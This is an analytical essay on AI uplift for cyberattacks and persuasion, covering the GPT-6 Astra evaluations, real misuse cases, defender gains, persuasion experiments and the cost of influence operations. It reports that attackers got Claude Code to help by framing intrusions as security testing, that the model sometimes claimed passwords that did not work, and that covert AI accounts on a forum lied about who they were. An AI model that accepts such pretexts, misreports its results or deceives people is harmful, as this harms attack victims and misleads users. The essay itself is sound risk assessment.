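On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. When it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI concluded that it did meet the Critical threshold for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

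The security company Irregular also tested Astra and was more reserved. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because a model could find serious flaws in well-protected software and still fail to break into an organisation whose other defences catch it.

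Irregular's scores on individual skills suggest where the difficulty lies:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, which AISI's ranges do not test. If detection is now what limits attackers, a model could improve greatly at other skills without breaking into many more well-defended companies, though the same improvement could matter immediately against companies that can't detect an intruder.

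OpenAI's Critical threshold includes no comparison with what attackers can already do, so reaching it doesn't show how much Astra adds. A leading intelligence agency already employs people to find unknown flaws, and Astra might help it find more of them faster. Astra could give a small gang an ability that is hard to get with money alone, if the gang could get the model to carry out harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use before release, so the risk from the released model depends partly on how well those protections work. The threshold is meant to describe what a model could do without them.

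### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks happen outside the artificial conditions of a test, but nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) reviewed the misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published up to mid-2025. Attackers used models to look things up, to write and debug malicious software, and to produce text for fraudulent messages. The attackers worked faster, but the reports described no new methods of attack.

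The counterfactual uplift was mostly modest, because a search engine, a programming forum or a hired writer could have done most of this work. But faster work can still mean more victims. The reports also cover only the companies' own customers, so they miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

Agents appeared in the reports soon afterwards. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Every technique was familiar, and a gang could have done the same, but the small number of people needed seems new. The same report described a seller in Britain with little skill of his own who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200. He gained a great deal from the AI, but his customers gained much less because they could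 already rent ransomware elsewhere.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes Anthropic's best-known case. A group that Anthropic called GTG-1002, and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a small number of them. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the work as a security company's tests of its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

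Outside researchers disputed how much this meant. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told *Ars Technica* that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others compared the AI to Metasploit, which made hackers more productive without transforming what they could do. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other defenders needed to check its account. Anthropic's own report partly supported the doubts about the AI's contribution, since the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools and people had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

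The 80–90% figure also may not measure labour saved. A simple scanning program may send 99% of the messages in an attack without contributing 99% of what the attack achieves. If the figure does represent labour saved, and the remaining human work stays the same, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because checking false claims takes time and a spy agency may be short of something else, such as analysts who can read what it steals.

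Without AI, GTG-1002 could probably have attacked any one of those 30 organisations, since a state can pay skilled people to use open-source tools. It is much less certain that the group would have attacked all 30 in the same period. Using Claude also had a disadvantage, because Anthropic noticed and closed the group's accounts, which would not have happened to a team of human hackers. The GTG-1002 case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can replace labour in espionage, but weak evidence that it gives attackers any new ability.

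A case from early 2026 is more worrying in one respect, because the attackers had less skill to begin with. Amazon reported in February that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which guard the edge of a company's network. The break-ins spanned over 55 countries and took about five weeks. The attackers got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, and they moved on to easier victims when they met better defences. Amazon judged that their skills were limited and that an attack on this scale would once have needed a larger and more capable team.

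Criminals automated password guessing long before AI, so they could have opened many of those firewalls anyway. AI probably helped more with planning, writing scripts and moving through networks afterwards. If Amazon's judgement is right, this is the volume effect that a comparison of success rates would miss. It also fits AISI's results, which suggest that today's models are most dangerous to weakly defended networks.

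### What defenders gain

The human trials and the practice networks included no defenders, but a model that helps a criminal find a flaw can also help the owner find it first. Happe describes several early successes. Google used AI to extend its automated testing of open-source software and had credited it with finding 26 flaws by November 2024. A Google agent called Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the researcher Sean Heelan found one in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model. o3 spotted the flaw in eight of 100 runs of the same request. A defender needs to find a flaw only once to repair it, so this success rate can be useful even though it would be poor for a human expert.

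AISI also used frontier models to test its own cloud systems. Its July 2026 case study reports that the models found settings that weakened security, which AISI then corrected. The methods that required more human effort gave the most useful results. So defenders are also limited by labour, perhaps more than attackers are. Happe cites an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. An AI system that does the routine part of defenders' work could help them as much as it helps attackers.

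The gains may not cancel out. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the cost of running the best models could favour attackers. Suppose it costs $1,000 to search one system thoroughly. A company with 1,000 systems would have to spend $1 million to search them all, while an attacker could spend $5,000 on five of them and might need only one flaw. The argument is strongest for settings and software unique to one company, because when many companies use the same program, its maker can pay for one search and send everyone the fix.

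A security update protects only those who install it, and some devices still lack important updates months after those updates come out. AI that finds flaws faster will lead to more updates, and attackers can use each one to work out where the flaw is. Companies that update quickly would become safer, but slower ones could be worse off, at least for a while.

Early access to strong models gives defenders only a short head start, because leading open-weight models are only a few months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has argued that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. A large software maker could find and repair many flaws in a few months, but a small hospital may not have installed the repairs by then. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent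 models, though the number of flaws found doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### Which judgements of "limited uplift" still hold

Some of the reassuring judgements of 2024 and 2025 are now out of date. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that AI outperformed traditional tools and manual methods at finding and exploiting flaws in real software. In their tests, Llama 3 attacked a Windows machine by itself 85 times and never exploited a flaw. These findings fairly described the models they tested, but after the practice-network results and OpenAI's finding about Astra, they are not a sound basis for judging current models.

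A judgement from 2026 became outdated nearly as quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Within months, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. The network had no defenders. Six in ten may not count as reliable either, but an attacker who can try many victims doesn't need the reliability that a paying client would expect from an expert.

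RAND found mostly insignificant uplift from the chatbots of 2025. This is the clearest case of a careful, honestly reported trial that would now mislead a government that relied on it.

GTG-1002 and the firewall attacks are both consistent with the claim that attackers use AI mainly to do familiar things faster, but the newer evidence has not tested that claim. No one has shown how an AI agent compares with the services a criminal could buy instead, or how often today's models succeed against a company that is actively defending itself. Sperisen and colleagues and AISI both want future tests to include active defenders. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on how good the defenders are, but they would come closer to measuring whether AI is increasing the number of successful attacks or only of attempts.

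## AI against human persuaders in controlled experiments

Persuasion experiments come closer to a counterfactual test than the hacking trials do, because researchers can have an AI system and a human argue for the same thing and compare how many minds each changes. How much the comparison shows about uplift depends heavily on which human they choose. A political party would otherwise use trained staff, so AI beating a random stranger from the internet is little evidence that it would help the party. The stranger is a fair comparison for a lone activist with no budget, who would otherwise write the messages himself.

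The human persuaders in early studies were mostly strangers. Hackenburg and Ibrahim objected that research showing AI to be as persuasive as humans on political issues took its human messages from non-experts on crowd-sourcing websites, whose messages can be poor. These writers often had no reason to try hard because their pay did not depend on changing anyone's mind.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The AI side ranged from short health messages by GPT-3, a model from 2020, to live conversations with the much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the human side ranged from ordinary survey participants to foreign propagandists.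 An average over such different comparisons doesn't describe the choice between AI and human persuaders that any particular campaign faces.

### Propaganda, quizzes and debates

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used the most realistic comparator in the early research, which was real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. In December 2021 the researchers asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, either after reading an article about it or without reading one.

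| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, better instructions and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3 raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, but this was 3.9 points less than the existing propaganda did. A test of marginal risk would therefore have found no gain in persuasiveness, though a researcher without the human articles would have reported a powerful new propaganda tool. The last row does show a gain, but Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers that they then reported, so some of the selected articles probably scored well by chance. The human standard was also low, since only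 about half of the readers thought the original propaganda was well written.

AI could still have helped these propagandists by saving them work. *Generative propaganda* tested this by showing people articles about the war in Ukraine that DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website, published before and after it began using AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published considerably more with AI and that its articles stayed as credible and persuasive as before.

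Later experiments replaced articles with live conversation, where AI did better. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set GPT-4 against human debaters in a study of 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information about the other person. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, this figure counts only debates with a clear result, and the information included age, gender and political affiliation. Reports often say that AI raised the odds of persuasion by 81%, but this appears to be the same finding, since odds 81% better than even equal a 64.4% chance. The humans in this comparison had no personal information, so both the persuader and the available information differed.

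Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a partner in a chat window argued for one of the two possible answers to each question. On average, the partner had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 67.5% of the time when paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when paired with a human.

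These percentages make both kinds of partner look more persuasive than they were, since many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore also had 180 people take the quiz alone, who answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. When a partner argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 15.1 points lower than this with Claude and 7.8 points lower with a human, so Claude was about twice as effective at misleading people as an amateur with money at stake.

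Claude's lead over human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested in a second experiment, started about seven points ahead of the earlier human partners and had lost nearly all of that lead by the end. The human partners stayed equally persuasive throughout. People seem to have become wary after catching the AI in a falsehood. Once a quiz taker had confidently resisted a wrong answer from Claude, later compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, while the same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. People can learn this wariness more easily in a quiz than in politics, because they often know when a trivia answer is wrong.

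*This House Debates AI*, an early comparison, describes 100 formal debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. The AI won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. However, the judges decided who had debated better, and a speaker can win a debate without changing anyone's opinion.

### World-class debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that addressed most of these weaknesses. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute supported the study, which the researchers published in June and revised in November. They registered their plans for all four experiments before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results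 afterwards.

The first three experiments worked in much the same way. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and all were told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

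The human persuaders included ordinary people from the same recruitment website, people who had won places through a four-round persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had competed at world championship level. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, held about five practice conversations each, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

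| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | AI's lead on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | No selection for skill | 8.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Research, live practice, £1,000 bonuses | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance, £140 an hour, cash prizes | 5.9 points |

The comparator mattered here too. AI still outperformed the debaters, but its lead over them was little more than half its lead over random laypeople. Hackenburg and colleagues also report a lead of 6.0 points over the debaters, from an analysis that compares them only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved people almost twice as far as the canvassers did.

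Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human debater who was more persuasive than AI. This is limited evidence, because each debater held only about 18 conversations on average, too few to measure one person's ability well. Still, the debaters' results differed so little that the statistical model detected no variation in skill among them. A campaign would probably gain very little by choosing the best debater from this group, though more persuasive people may exist outside it.

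In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the first experiment. Coaching may not explain the whole improvement, because there were no uncoached debaters for comparison and those who took part may have been keener or more experienced by then.

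### More claims in less time

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems down and made them write shorter messages.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the target of 51 words. The researchers therefore changed the instructions every day, so that later messages would make up for earlier ones:

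**New target = (51 − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)**

Suppose the researchers had collected 40% of the conversations and the AI had averaged 60 words per message. The new target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. In the actual experiment, the restricted AI ended up averaging 55 words per message and waiting 92 seconds, almost exactly like a debater.

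The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, which put it level with the coached debaters. So most of AI's lead over these debaters came from how much it could write in the time allowed. The restriction may not explain all of AI's lead over the uncoached debaters, who trailed by 6.0 points in the first experiment. The experiment also can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the researchers limited both at once.

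The content of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. The researchers used software to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans. The returns diminish, however, since the restricted AI kept roughly 70% of the effect with about a third as many claims.

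This explanation is plausible but not proven, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A persuader who makes many claims may also be better informed or more engaged. People's ratings do support the explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while people's sense of being understood fell by about seven. Style doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words of extreme confidence such as "absolutely", but the AI systems in the newer study used fewer such words than the humans did.

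Human persuaders may have preferred methods such as storytelling and listening, which they reported relying on more than facts in 71% of their conversations. AI outperformed them by 6.0 points in those conversations. Those conversations were also no more persuasive than the ones in which humans relied on facts.

False claims seem to work about as well as true ones. People were almost equally likely to feel that a persuader had lied to them whether few or many of its claims were inaccurate. A dishonest campaign therefore loses little by letting an AI system make things up, at least in a single conversation with someone who doesn't check.

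### Whether a human could supply the same volume

The counterfactual uplift test is harder to apply when AI's lead over human persuaders comes from writing more, faster. Speed makes each of these conversations more persuasive and would also let one AI system hold more of them in a day, whereas in hacking the quality of an attack and the number of attacks are separate factors.

Someone who counts only marginal risk could reply that people can also send a lot of text quickly without AI. In a real text-message campaign, workers can prepare long, well-researched answers and paste them in. The canvassers and debaters could not do this, because Hackenburg and colleagues turned off copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. They also could not start typing until the other person had replied, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed them. If the number of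 claims persuades people, a canvasser with good prepared answers might close much of the gap. The AI should be compared with that canvasser, since that is who a professional campaign would use.

If AI shifts each person's views almost twice as far as a canvasser does, a campaign could get the same total effect by hiring nearly twice as many canvassers, provided it could find enough people to talk to. For a government or a rich political party, the greater effect of each AI conversation therefore mostly saves money.

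The saving could be large, because at the £140 an hour that canvassers earned in the experiment, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages, even if the canvasser never has to wait for anyone. A small group without that money could not have bought expert persuasion at any useful scale, so its uplift is much closer to the AI's whole effect, which averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Even the restricted AI, which had no speed advantage, matched coached debaters, who are very scarce. Under OpenAI's net new criterion, which takes account of the actor and the cost, the small group has the stronger claim to have gained something new.

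More persuasion does not always cause more harm. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI could leave people better informed if it replaced worse advocacy. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The choice of comparator therefore affects estimates of both harm and persuasive skill.

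### Twenty-one pence for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations, because changing a survey answer costs participants no money. The 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The experiment compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

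People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

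AI mainly persuaded people to give more. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. It is also less clear why AI succeeded here than in the policy conversations. Earlier research by some of the same researchers had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, but this may only mean that they liked a conversation that had convinced them.

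Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the study substantially overstates this result, because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is involved. The objection is fair, since donors in AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity gave their own money, about £36.50 each (£824,297 from 22,583 donors). The experiment does show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but it gives little idea of how well AI would do at persuading someone to empty a savings account.

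### Ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations, and for half of them at least ten months had passed.

| Effect compared with the control group | Immediately | 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
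| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI effect was still detectable, though its true size could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The gap between the two shrank by nearly three quarters, while their ratio grew, mainly because the human effect had almost vanished. Describing AI as nearly five times as persuasive as the humans would therefore mislead, for the reason Koessler and colleagues gave about shark attacks.

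The decay is reassuring if the worry is that a single conversation could change a country's politics for years, but less so just before an election, when a campaign needs the effect to last only until people vote. The researchers did not measure the effect after a day or a week, so it is unclear how quickly most of it faded. People can also talk to an AI system repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up or whether people would grow wary, as they did in the quiz.

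The surviving 1.9 points are some evidence that people were not just saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear, because such an effect probably would not have lasted for months. Earlier conversations with AI or canvassers had no detectable effect on donations, however, when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. The follow-up was not preregistered, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results.

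### Volunteers, strangers and typed messages

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants pay attention to long messages and perhaps don't hold their views very strongly. Part of a canvasser's skill may be keeping someone at the door for the first ten seconds, which these experiments did not test. This weakens the claim that AI is better at a canvasser's whole job, but not the narrower finding that AI is more persuasive once somebody is listening, because the human persuaders had the same willing audience.

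The participants and persuaders were also strangers. People often discuss politics with friends, or health with their own doctor, and AI's lead over an unknown debater may not extend to someone they already trust. Typing may also have favored AI, since canvassers and debaters usually speak. Hackenburg and colleagues mention research that found only a small advantage for political videos over text, but watching a video differs from having a conversation, and nobody in their study met face to face.

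Linch thinks AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is still somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. The definition includes building relationships, attracting attention and inventing ideologies, none of which these experiments measured. Linch also admits to relying more on a general impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments. That is reasonable for judging total influence but works poorly for judging skill, because a very persuasive system with no audience would leave the same impression as a weak one.

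There is some evidence that laboratory tests can understate what AI can do. OpenAI had contractors compare GPT-4o's arguments with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran AI accounts on the forum. Linch reports that these accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. Ethical rules would forbid such lies in most experiments but would not stop a propagandist. However, the forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments, so they too were an unusually receptive audience.

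No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with expert persuaders. Outsiders can rerun the statistics because Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code, but they can read only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the rest because it is concerned about personal information and about someone using conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. A new experiment could avoid this limit on access and also let the professionals paste in prepared answers, as they might in a real text-message campaign.

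## Influence operations: whether better persuasion removes a real limit

The persuasion experiments had a willing audience, but an influence operation has to find one. If finding an audience is the hard part, AI could be more persuasive than expert humans and still add little to what propagandists can already do.

### Plenty of falsehoods, few readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that false content was never scarce. It is free online, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active people, who tend to be strongly partisan or to distrust institutions, consumes most of it. More supply would matter only if these people wanted more than they could find, and the researchers see no sign that they do. These readers are also easy to satisfy, because they care less about the details of a false story than about the broad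 narrative it supports.

Higher-quality falsehoods would change little for similar reasons. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. Reliable publishers can use AI too, and they start with a far larger audience. The researchers cite an estimate that, to overcome that advantage, AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. AI can also tailor a message to each reader, but that doesn't make the message cheaper to deliver.

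Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply the argument to the 2024 elections. They say the predicted large effects of AI did not appear, and they think politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more. They also point out that most attempts at mass persuasion do badly, with or without AI. In one experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no change in turnout or opinions of the candidates.

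This is strong evidence against the fear that AI will change politics by flooding the internet with text. In the expected-harm formula, a post that nobody reads barely counts as an attempt. But the argument is weaker if AI makes articles more convincing rather than more numerous. If people's attention is fixed, ten times as many articles have to compete for the same readers, while a more convincing article persuades more of the people who read it.

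The failure of advertising is also weak evidence about the effects of a long conversation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people on social media and later feed them false claims, but they set this aside as entirely speculative. That was fair in 2023, but experiments have since shown that AI can be very persuasive in conversations with willing strangers. Nobody has shown, however, that large numbers of strangers would befriend a propagandist's chatbot.

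Their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies, as they acknowledge. Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, studied Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and found that political elites increasingly use AI for propaganda, though to different degrees and in different ways. Attention limits a government less if it already controls the main broadcasters. Such a government may also gain less from AI, because it can reach and pressure people without it.

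People who expect AI to matter more usually point to labour. Influence operations involve writing posts, translating them and answering replies, and AI may make this work affordable for small firms that could not pay for it before. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI lowers the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services.

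AI's ability to hold private conversations could matter more to influence operations than its ability to write cheaply. A hired worker can talk to only a few people at a time, which is one reason propagandists mostly broadcast. AI largely removes that limit, but people still have to reply, so its effect depends on how many will talk to a political chatbot and what it costs to get them to do so.

### The price of a persuaded voter

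In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both how persuasive a chatbot is once people are listening and how much it costs to get them to listen. They ran two experiments with a total of 10,417 people to measure persuasiveness, then bought advertisements to measure the cost.

In the first experiment, which began in December 2024, some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers chose this video because it had worked very well in earlier research. Other people exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy using techniques taught to door-to-door canvassers. The video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage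 points compared with an unrelated video. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the increase remained in both groups.

The second experiment replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered three issues and included a conservative position, opposition to a higher minimum wage. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on the more detailed five-point scale. Since a conversation takes much longer than an advertisement, the chatbot also persuaded people less per minute of attention.

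The cost calculation is simple:

**Cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / average effect on that person**

The cost of persuading someone is hard to estimate because people in a paid survey watch an advertisement much more carefully than people waiting for a YouTube video to start. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Campaign professionals told them that reaching 1,000 people cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or five cents each. At that price and effect, an advertiser has to reach 2,000 people to persuade one, which costs about $100.

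To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers advertised conversations with it on Meta's platforms, first to unpaid participants and then for a $1 payment. They also worked out what it would cost to recruit people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
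| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from recruiting and paying people. Running the model costs about five cents per conversation, so even a free model would hardly change the result.

The chatbot looks cheaper, but Chen and colleagues concluded that it did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, because it was hard to use at scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 of them if it talked to them all. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

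On Meta, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, or 0.9%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Averaged over everyone who saw the offer, the chatbot's assumed effect of 5 points is about 0.044 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points for a YouTube advertisement. The chatbot is a hundred times as effective as an advertisement per conversation, but so few people talk to it that this advantage disappears. If a campaign could show the offer to 130 million American adults, it would persuade about 57,000 of them. The researchers think even this may be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other senders.

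### What the price depends on

Chen and colleagues reduced the effect of the advertisements by 99% but did not reduce the effect of the chatbot. They acknowledge this, and they had reasons to discount advertisements heavily, since field experiments usually find tiny effects and professionals tend to overestimate how persuasive their messages are. But this choice determines which method ranks as cheaper. With these numbers, the cost of persuading one voter through advertising is $1 divided by the share of the advertisement's effect that survives outside the survey. If 14% survives, as the median expert thought, that cost is about $7. Advertising is cheaper than the chatbot, which costs $53 per persuaded voter, whenever more than about 2% survives.

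The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people recruited through Prolific. The calculation also counts anyone who newly supports a policy as a "persuaded voter", though that person may not vote or may vote for the same candidate as before. It is therefore much more useful for identifying what limits AI persuasion than for estimating its price.

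The earlier study found chatbots and advertisements about equally persuasive, but chatbots did better when three of the same researchers repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models from four companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers instead used their earlier study's result, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants.

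Better models may not explain the whole improvement. The chatbots in the new study typically wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as before, and their instructions had also changed. A second experiment, in November 2025, tested even newer models but included no human persuader. It did show how easily a propagandist could choose the wrong instructions. GPT-5 moved people by 11.0 points when told to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research, but by 20.4 points when simply told to persuade.

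The new study measured only immediate effects and did not estimate the cost of finding an audience. The table illustrates how the $53 estimate would change if the lasting effect grew by half, in line with the immediate results on immigration. It also shows the effect of some other changes.

| Illustration | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
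| Chatbot half as persuasive outside a survey | $2.64 | 2.5 pp | $106 |
| Chatbot 50% more persuasive | $2.64 | 7.5 pp | $35 |
| Finding a listener costs half as much | $1.35 | 5 pp | $27 |
| Listener is already using the chatbot | $0.05 | 5 pp | $1 |

More persuasive models lower the cost per persuaded voter even though attention is a bottleneck, as sceptics rightly say, because a campaign's total effect is the number of listeners multiplied by the average effect on each. Doubling the effect on each listener therefore gains as much as doubling the number of listeners. But the effect on each listener has a limit. Even if the chatbot persuaded everyone who talked to it, at $2.64 per conversation it would still cost $2.64 per voter, and the last row of the table is already cheaper than that.

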